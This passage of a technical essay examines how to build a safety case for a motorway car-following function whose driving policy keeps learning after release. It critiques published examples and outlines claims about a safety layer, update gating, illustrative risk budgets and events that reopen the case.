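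The time limit, however, applies to every mission. The average of 23.48 steps shows that at least some missions exceeded it, but the averages below 20 don't rule out missions that did. To test the requirement, the team would count the missions that went over the limit. If there were none in 1,000, the team could claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of missions exceed the limit. PRISM's figure of 17.52 is also an average, but the program could calculate the probability of exceeding 20 hazardous steps if a counter for them were added to the model.

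The printed formulas contain mistakes. The model defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as arrival at the destination, but the properties to be checked swap these numbers. Taken literally, they require a collision on at least 60% of missions and allow the vehicle to arrive on at most 10%. The reward formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so as printed it would give the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The results make sense only with the intended meanings, so the mistakes are probably in the paper and not in the software. In a real safety case, an assessor would have to compare the formulas with the code, since a property with the wrong state number could pass for the wrong reason.

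The 7.56% figure can't be right as described either, because a count out of 1,000 trials gives a percentage with at most one decimal place. It must be a misprint or come from a different number of runs, though this doesn't affect the conclusion much. More strikingly, about a third of the missions ended neither at the destination nor in a collision, which means that the vehicle ran out of energy. Successful missions ended with an average of 161 of the 250 energy units left, so the vehicles that ran out were probably stuck or circling rather than just slow. Similar behaviour on a motorway would itself be a hazard.

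### Neither worked example learns after release

Neither the QCar nor the delivery vehicle changes its policy after release. The QCar's "adaptive policy" adapts its behaviour to other drivers, but it was trained beforehand, and Sivakumar describes no later learning. The delivery vehicle was never deployed. Bragg and Habli's argument covers a system that changes, but it comes without evidence, so none of this work shows what evidence would be sufficient to show that a reconfiguration is safe.

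AMLAS-RL comes closest to addressing online learning when Imrie and colleagues discuss fine-tuning on the physical vehicle to correct for differences from the simulator. They treat this as further training, to which the same four data properties apply. A team can collect data with those properties on a test track, but the car-following fleet's training data depend on the day's traffic, so no training plan can ensure that they are balanced or complete.

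If every new policy needed a new safety case, software might be used to write it. Bragg and Habli raise the possibility of a learning system that produces its own argument and evidence, and call it highly contentious. Sivakumar tested a modest version by asking the language model GPT-4 to generate 48 safety cases, 16 for each of three systems with a published case to compare against. The results were close to the originals in meaning, and the assessors judged them moderately to mostly reasonable. Newer models would presumably write better ones. However, the QCar case needed at least 70 more crossings, which a language model can't supply by rewriting the argument.

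A limited search for newer work found no published safety case for a road vehicle whose policy keeps changing in use. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) concerns argument patterns for driving systems built on models that combine vision, language and action. It cites the QCar case and a case study by Kodama and colleagues on a continuous assurance argument for automated driving, but developers can also maintain such an argument for a policy that changes only through ordinary releases.

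In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) propose SAFE-RL, a framework that supports development, validation and deployment, because they find it hard to construct safety cases for reinforcement learning. They demonstrate it on three applications, all in small uncrewed aircraft, and presented it as a poster with a three-minute talk at a conference on AI engineering. They describe reinforcement learning as a way for systems to adapt to changing environments. That doesn't by itself mean their aircraft learn in service, because a frozen policy with a memory can also adapt.

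## An argument structure for a driving component that keeps learning

There is no published example to copy, so the argument below for the car-following fleet uses published patterns. Its numbers are illustrative, and no assessor has examined it. Before writing any claims, the manufacturer has to decide whether it wants an assessor to approve each release, the test for each update, or a set of limits that hold for every policy.

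### Freezing, gating or bounding the policy

The familiar strategy is *freezing*, in which the manufacturer retrains the policy centrally, say once a quarter, and an assessor approves each release. The fleet then drives 136,500 hours on one policy. If no dangerous event occurs in that time, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about one in 45,000 hours, compared with one in 500 hours for a policy that lasts a day. One in 45,000 is still far from one in 10 million, so even a frozen policy needs other evidence. Drivers also lose the daily adaptation, and the cars keep any flaw until the next release. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for autonomous systems at the consultancy Adelard, point out that leaving a system alone can be riskier than updating it, for instance when somebody has found a critical flaw.

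*Gating* keeps the nightly updates and puts each one through an automatic test. If people had to repeat a four-week assessment every night instead, 28 assessments would be in progress at any time, and the fleet would always drive policies four weeks old. Engineers can reduce the work by renewing only the evidence that an update affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes ReASSURE, a method that identifies the affected parts of a case and uses cost tags, assigned in advance, to decide which evidence to renew first. However, a nightly test can't detect a doubling of very rare crashes. Gating may also fail to satisfy ISO/PAS 8800. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) says that this standard requires re-approval of any modified AI system before it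 returns to operation. An assessor may not accept an automatic test as approval.

*Bounding* means arguing that the car is safe with every policy the learner can reach. Nobody can list those policies, so the engineers assume that the policy may request any acceleration at any moment, and they rely on the safety layer to correct it. The assessor approves the layer once, but the manufacturer has to develop it to ASIL D and accept its pessimistic following distances, 39 metres at 30 m/s on a dry road and 79 metres on a wet one, which rule out some of what drivers wanted the policy to learn. Mistakes also spread further than with the other strategies, because a wrong assumption in the layer affects every policy and every car at once.

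Bloomfield and colleagues give two conditions for this kind of design. Engineers must be able to find a safe and useful operating region and describe it in terms that are easier to assure than the learned component. A monitor must also be able to detect in time that the system is leaving that region. Car-following plausibly meets both conditions, because the region depends only on a gap and two speeds. Nobody has such a simple description for a robotaxi policy crossing a crowded junction, so freezing the policy is probably the better choice there.

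The safety argument for the car-following fleet is best based on bounding, with gating as support. The bounding layer meets the safety goals on its own, and the gate prevents the policy from relying on the layer too often. The manufacturer also keeps a frozen baseline policy as a fallback.

### The claims in outline

The argument applies to the version of the function in which nobody watches the road. It covers speed and distance, and steering needs a separate safety case.

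The **top claim** is that the car-following function presents no unreasonable risk on motorways without snow or ice, at up to 30 m/s, from its release to its withdrawal.

1. The safety layer meets its safety goals whatever acceleration the policy requests.
   - 1a. The layer's rules keep the car safe if their assumptions hold.
   - 1b. The layer's software and electronics carry out those rules.
2. The assumptions hold, or the car detects in time that one has failed and switches to a safe setting.
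3. Learning changes the policy's parameters and nothing else.
   - 3a. The learning software cannot write to any other part of the system.
   - 3b. The policy's driving stays within stated limits.
4. Every policy has passed the update gate, and the manufacturer can withdraw it.
5. The remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Stated events reopen the safety case.

Claims 1 and 2 adapt an Adelard template for a machine-learning component surrounded by guards and recovery actions. Claims 3, 4 and 6 adapt the Adelard template for change, whose claims are that the agreed changes are right, the team carries them out correctly, and the organisation can handle further changes. The step from one policy to the next has its own claim, as in Bragg and Habli's argument.

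A side claim has to show that the six claims together support the top claim. The function acts on traffic only through the acceleration that reaches the brakes and the motor. That acceleration can cause harm by being too high or too low, and the layer has a safety goal for each case. Claim 2 covers the conditions under which the layer works, claim 3 states that learning cannot bypass it, and claim 4 states a limit on how often the car needs it. Claim 5 covers the harm that is still possible when the layer works and these claims hold, and claim 6 covers later changes. A reviewer could object that this reasoning starts from the movement of a single car and could miss effects that arise only when many such cars share a road.

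Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments for AI-based systems. They expect a combination of extended methods to bring these systems only part of the way to the integrity of conventional ones. The cause of each doubt matters because the remedies differ. More measurements can establish how hard a car brakes, but they can't reveal a hazard missing from the outline.

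### Claim 1: any requested acceleration

The layer's first safety goal is to maintain the following distance, which it does by braking harder when the policy requests too little braking. Its second is to prevent hard braking when traffic doesn't require it. A machine-checked proof supports claim 1a, and the ASIL D work products support claim 1b.

The tests for claim 1b don't need a learned policy. Testers can replace the policy with a program that sends the most awkward requests they can think of, such as full acceleration behind a braking lorry, or a jump from +2 to -3 m/s² and back at every step. The program can also send requests late or not at all. Testers can also train a second learner, rewarded for causing collisions, to search for requests that defeat the layer. If it found none in a million simulated trips, that result would still apply after the next nightly update.

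This follows advice from aviation. Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009), recommends that engineers examine the hazards an adaptive component can introduce and the measures against them, rather than try to show that its neural network is correct. But he considers functions that adapt all the time especially hard to certify, and he expects aircraft to switch to an adaptive mode only when the conventional controls can't cope. The car-following function instead learns in ordinary traffic and falls back on conventional control when something goes wrong. That is easier to defend if the conventional control can handle every emergency, which claims 1 and 2 have to show.

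A correct proof can still leave the car unsafe if the engineers forgot an assumption. Rushby uses a solver to find such omissions. The engineers state the claim as a theorem,

$$A_1, \dots, A_n,\; S \;\vdash\; C,$$

which means that the design $S$ satisfies the claim $C$ under the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$. The solver then looks for counterexamples. In Rushby's example, which is very loosely based on the fuel-control computers of an Airbus A340-600, two controllers receive the same sensor data, and a checker raises an alarm if their outputs differ. The solver kept finding wrong outputs without an alarm until the model included three assumptions:

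- If both controllers are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If they receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
- If they receive the same input, it is correct.

A safety layer that runs on two processors would need much the same assumptions. The assumption of correct input is the most troublesome, because slush on the radar can give both processors the same wrong gap, and their outputs will then match even though the braking is wrong. The solver can't establish whether the input is correct, but the engineers now know that they have to address this under claim 2. The solver finds only omissions within the model. Rushby's model doesn't cover a shared power supply, for example, so engineers have to consider that separately.

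Software as simple as the layer might contain no faults at all, and Rushby and Littlewood base a reliability calculation on the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that the policy brakes too late in one cut-in in 1,000, and that experts put the chance of any fault in the layer's logic at 1 in 1,000. In a suitable architecture, the two probabilities multiply, so the policy and layer fail together in about one cut-in in a million. The manufacturer should treat this as extra margin, because the ASIL D allocation gives the policy no credit and tomorrow's policy could be ten times worse. The multiplication also doesn't apply to needless interventions, since a faulty layer can brake hard even when the policy is right.

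### Claim 2: assumptions and fallbacks

The safety layer's main assumptions vary in how well a car can check them:

| Assumption | How the car checks it | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The car can brake at 6 m/s² | Compares requested and measured deceleration | The layer enforces 79 metres |
| Full braking starts within half a second | Times every command | A backup brake controller takes over and slows the car |
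| The gap reading is at most 2 metres too long | Compares radar and camera | The layer uses the shorter reading |
| At least one sensor detects every vehicle ahead | Notices vehicles that first appear at a very short distance | The layer brakes, and the car reports the event |
| The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Has no advance check | The layer brakes as hard as it can |

The assumptions about undetected vehicles and about the braking of the vehicle ahead are checked too late or not at all, so the manufacturer has to count any failure of these assumptions as remaining risk under claim 5.

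Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of guard. An *environment guard* detects conditions outside the intended ones, such as snow. A *behaviour guard* compares inputs and outputs with fixed limits. A *health guard* checks for signs that a neural network is under strain. A health guard on the policy would be awkward if it used a confidence measure that the network learns along with its task, because that measure needs a new threshold whenever the network changes, which for the fleet would be every night. Another measure also suits models that change regularly, because it treats the network as a black box. It is computed by slightly changing the network's most important inputs and counting how often the answer stays the same.

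Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because it could make a guard's behaviour impossible to verify. The car-following layer can't fully meet that rule, because its camera reading comes from a neural network. The team can at least freeze this network, put a health guard on it, and never use the camera reading to brake less than the radar reading requires.

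The braking check has a serious weakness because a car can measure its full braking only when it brakes fully. If the fleet does this 40 times a week, each of the 1,000 cars does it about once every 25 weeks, so worn brakes or unsuitable tyres may show up only in an emergency. The safest answer is to reverse the default, so that the layer enforces the 79-metre setting and switches to 39 metres only if the road is dry, the tyres suit the temperature, and the car has recently shown that it can brake hard enough, for example in a workshop test. Many cars would then spend most of their time at the longer distance, and their drivers would benefit less from the learning.

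The checks can also cause danger. Rushby describes an incident on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. While the pilots were recovering the Airbus A300 from a violent upset, the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees a second. The monitoring system treated this reading as implausible and reset a data bus, so the pilots lost their instruments during the recovery. Similarly, if a car's software discards closing speeds of 30 m/s because vehicles on motorways normally move, it will discard the reading from a stationary lorry. Engineers therefore have to test every plausibility check with real emergencies as well as sensor faults.

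According to *CUBICS*, existing monitoring methods also usually cannot carry their results up through a modular argument. The team would have to work out how a given rate of missed brake faults affects the top claim.

### Claim 3: what learning may change

The nightly merge may change the policy's parameters, but the camera's detection network, the safety layer, the reward formula, the gate and the stored baseline must stay as the assessor approved them. Conventional engineering provides most of the evidence for claim 3a. The safety layer has its own processor or protected memory, and an update package has room only for the policy's parameters. At every start, the car computes an error-detecting code over all the other software and compares it with the approved value. Testers try to defeat these measures with oversized packages and forbidden memory accesses. They also have to consider attackers,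 because a hacked car could send false driving data to the server. The server can limit how much any one car influences the merge.

The policy can still invalidate measurements behind claims 1 and 2 through the way it drives, for instance by following lorries into their spray or overheating the brakes. A distinction in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) helps here. An update that preserves a component's *interface contract*, the agreed terms that other parts rely on, may need only local re-assurance, whereas one that changes the contract may invalidate several other claims.

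For the policy, a contract about data formats would be too narrow. Claim 3b needs a contract that also covers driving:

- The policy requests between -3 and +2 m/s² and changes its request by at most 2 m/s² each second.
- In steady traffic, it keeps to the range of gaps for which the team has measured the sensor errors.
- It needs the safety layer at most once in ten hours.
- It keeps the brakes no hotter on average than the baseline policy does.

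The layer can enforce the limits on requests and the minimum gap at every moment. The intervention rate and the average brake temperature can be measured only after some driving, so a policy could exceed the limits on them for hours before anyone notices. The layer still has to keep the car safe during that time.

Bloomfield and colleagues also consider the objection that a component may change too often for any change process to keep up. They suggest continually monitoring its performance and defining acceptable regions for its parameters. The driving contract is a more useful kind of region for a neural network, because the network's individual weights have no physical meaning.

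### Claim 4: the gate, staged release and withdrawal

Under UL 4600, an argument is valid if evidence supports all its claims and that evidence rests on objective data, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Test results for one day's policy are not objective data about the next day's, so claim 4 needs new evidence every morning. The update gate provides this evidence by comparing each candidate with the frozen baseline.

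Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a phased roll-out when the full effect of a change is hard to predict. In the fleet, each policy could run in 50 cars on its first day and move to the other 950 the next morning if nothing has gone wrong. The 50 cars drive 75 hours in a day, so at the contract's limit of one intervention in ten hours they should record about 7 or 8 interventions. If the alarm is set at 13, a policy exactly at the limit would trigger it falsely on about 4% of days, and a policy at twice the limit would trigger it on about 73%. The test is crude, but the phased roll-out reduces the first day's exposure to a new policy from 1,500 hours to 75.

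Staged release puts two policies on the road at once, and Bloomfield and colleagues ask for processes to ensure that different versions interact safely. The layer's following distance helps because it doesn't depend on who or what is driving the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The safety case also needs evidence that a policy can be withdrawn. Once a month, the manufacturer could return 50 cars to the baseline without warning the operations team, then measure how long this takes and check whether any car keeps the newer policy.

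The gate's weakness with very rare crashes would defeat the safety argument if claim 4 had to support the top claim alone. But claim 1 has to hold even for a dangerous policy that passes the gate, and the gate has to check the contract's limits on interventions and other frequent events. An assessor can reasonably accept a gate for that purpose even if it would be far too weak to show that the crash rate is low.

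An assessor might still insist that people approve every modified policy, as a strict reading of ISO/PAS 8800 suggests. The manufacturer could then collect the nightly changes and release one approved policy a month. The other five claims would stay the same, but the scheme would become fleet retraining with a short release cycle, so drivers would not get the learning during normal use that they were promised.

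### Needless braking

Claim 1 includes a limit on needless braking, which can endanger people in the vehicles behind. Bloomfield and colleagues list guards that intervene too readily among the doubts about monitor designs, and recommend analysing the whole system to balance missed dangers against false alarms.

Some needless braking comes from the policy. It could learn that a short, firm brake application discourages other drivers from cutting in. The layer can prevent this by limiting the policy's braking to 1.5 m/s² unless the layer calculates that harder braking is needed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, this limit reduces the necessary gap from about 7 metres to 2.3. The limit on how quickly requests may change prevents the policy from alternating rapidly between values that are each acceptable. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a monitor may not detect this instability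 if every output stays within the permitted region.

False obstacles are harder to deal with because the layer itself triggers the braking. Suppose the radar and the camera each report one false obstacle per 1,000 hours. If the layer brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the fleet brakes hard unnecessarily about three times a day. If it brakes only when both do, it doesn't brake for real vehicles that only one sensor has detected.

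A compromise is to brake at 3 m/s² for half a second when only one sensor reports an obstacle, then brake fully if the report persists. The car needs a longer following distance to make up for the delay. With the numbers used to calculate the 39-metre distance, it covers 15.25 metres before it responds, 15.1 metres during the half-second of moderate braking, and 72.5 metres from then until it stops. Subtracting the 56.25 metres that the vehicle ahead needs to stop leaves about 47 metres. The extra 8 metres would let the car avoid full braking for every false obstacle that lasts less than half a second. More persistent ones, such as a metal sign that both sensors misinterpret, would still cause full braking.

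### Whether QM is justified for the policy

The argument allocates ASIL D to the safety layer and QM to the policy. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that a QM-rated component can still need further safety analysis, contrary to common belief. In their example, a driver-assistance function lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component mistakes a similar road next to the motorway for the motorway, so the car offers the function where it doesn't work properly.

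The paper's ISO 26262 analysis rates the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which together mean QM. Low exposure keeps the component at QM, since E4 with the same severity and controllability would give ASIL B. The paper's ISO 21448 analysis gives the same severity and controllability. Because both are above zero, ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk, even though nothing has failed. The paper assumes, without measuring it, that this risk is too high, then derives further requirements, such as checking the car's location with three kinds of sensor. The example therefore shows a gap in the usual procedure, but not how dangerous QM-rated components are in practice.

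The car-following policy gets its QM rating through ASIL decomposition instead. For insufficient braking, that allocation is sound if the layer is independent of the policy and meets the safety goal on its own.

The same allocation works for needless braking only if the layer limits that too. If the policy brakes at 3 m/s² with another car close behind, plausible ratings are S2, E4 and C2, which give ASIL B. Either the policy's developers have to meet that level, or the layer has to prevent the braking. If the layer limits the policy's braking to 1.5 m/s², the policy can only cause a milder event, with plausible ratings of S1, E4 and C1, which give QM.

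The milder event still has severity and controllability above zero, so ISO 21448 requires the team to assess it. Abbaspour and colleagues add that following ISO/PAS 8800 is essential once a team finds such hazards in an AI component. Under QM, the manufacturer doesn't have to apply ASIL D development methods to a neural network, but the policy still needs a safety analysis and the rules on re-approval still apply.

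### Claim 5: acceptable remaining risk

Some hazards remain even if claims 1 to 4 hold, and the manufacturer has to show that their combined risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that ISO 21448 permits for judging this. "Globally at least as good" requires the new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. A positive risk balance requires the new system's benefits to outweigh its new risks. Minimum endogenous mortality limits how much the system may add to people's ordinary risk of death. "As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, requires every further safety measure whose benefit justifies its cost.

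The manufacturer needs a fixed limit as well as ALARP. The best affordable snow detector might still miss one snowfall in fifty, which could satisfy ALARP and be far too dangerous. Conversely, a system that meets its limit could lack an obvious and cheap improvement. Suppose the fixed limit is one severe injury in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ an hour. An invented risk budget could look like this:

| Remaining hazard | Events per hour | Chance of a severe injury | Severe injuries per hour |
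|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors miss a slower vehicle | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A vehicle cuts in too closely, then brakes hard | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 20 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The layer brakes hard for a false obstacle | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The layer fails when the policy needs it | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Learning affects these hazards very unevenly. If the policy leaves longer gaps and the number of cut-ins doubles, the total rises to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ and stays within the limit. If the policy comes to need the layer to intervene once a minute instead of once in ten hours, the layer's failures alone cause 3 × 10⁻⁶ severe injuries an hour, 30 times the limit. This change is the easiest to detect, because the 50 cars in a staged release would record about 4,500 interventions in a day instead of 7 or 8. The manufacturer would also have time to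 react, because the total would not reach the limit until the intervention rate rose to six times its permitted value.

Missed vehicles are the largest item in the budget, and they would occur with a frozen policy too. The figure of one in a million assumes that the sensors fail independently. If spray hides a vehicle from both sensors in one encounter in 100,000, this item alone exceeds the limit fivefold. A better sensor might therefore improve safety more than a stricter update gate.

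ALARP requires a judgement about each possible improvement. Suppose a rear-facing radar at 50 euros a car would halve the injuries from needless braking, because the layer could brake more gently when another car is close behind. Over ten years, the 1,000 cars drive about 5.5 million hours, and the radar would prevent 0.027 severe injuries. Fitting it to every car would cost 50,000 euros, or about 1.8 million euros per severe injury prevented. The manufacturer and the approval authority would have to decide whether that is reasonable.

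The easiest way to reduce the risk from learning is to switch it off. This makes continued learning hard to justify under ALARP for this fleet, because its main benefits are comfort and energy savings. The manufacturer can argue that learning adds very little risk while the policy stays within its contract, or that a frozen policy becomes less suitable as cars and traffic change. It needs measurements to support the second argument. If the baseline policy drives as safely as the learned ones in the same traffic, ALARP favours the baseline unless the added risk is negligible or drivers value the learning enough to justify that risk.

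### Claim 6: events that reopen the case

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* identifies three sources of challenge to a safety case in operation: changed regulations, new safety evidence and a changed design. The engineers must assess each challenge for its effect on the original argument, but many find this difficult because they lack a systematic method. For the fleet, the manufacturer can link likely events to claims and immediate responses in advance:

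| Event | Claims to re-examine | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| A safety performance indicator crosses its threshold | 2, 3 and 4 | Stop learning and return to the baseline |
| A car violates the required gap without a recent cut-in | 1 and 2 | Enforce the longer distance in all cars |
| A supplier changes the brakes, a sensor or its software | 1, 2 and 5 | Hold back the change until the team has repeated the measurements |
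| Engineers change the reward or the learning algorithm | 3 and 4 | Learn only in simulation until the assessor agrees |
| A new law or standard takes effect | Any | Review the case before the deadline |

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) holds that a safety argument should never be invalid after deployment. It treats field data as the main source of improvement, with new standards, laws and safety mechanisms as further triggers. But an assumption can become false before anyone knows. A car's brakes might be weaker than assumed for weeks before it has to brake hard. A manufacturer can more realistically promise a maximum time between the first measurable sign of a problem and the response, and include the risk during that time in its risk budget.

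The table also can't include events that nobody has foreseen. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of hazard logs and incident reports, partly to check whether earlier assumptions about how often hazards occur still hold. For the car-following fleet, reviewers might find that cut-ins have become more common on one motorway, even though no indicator has crossed its threshold. They would then have to find out whether the traffic has changed for unrelated reasons or other drivers have learned how these cars respond.
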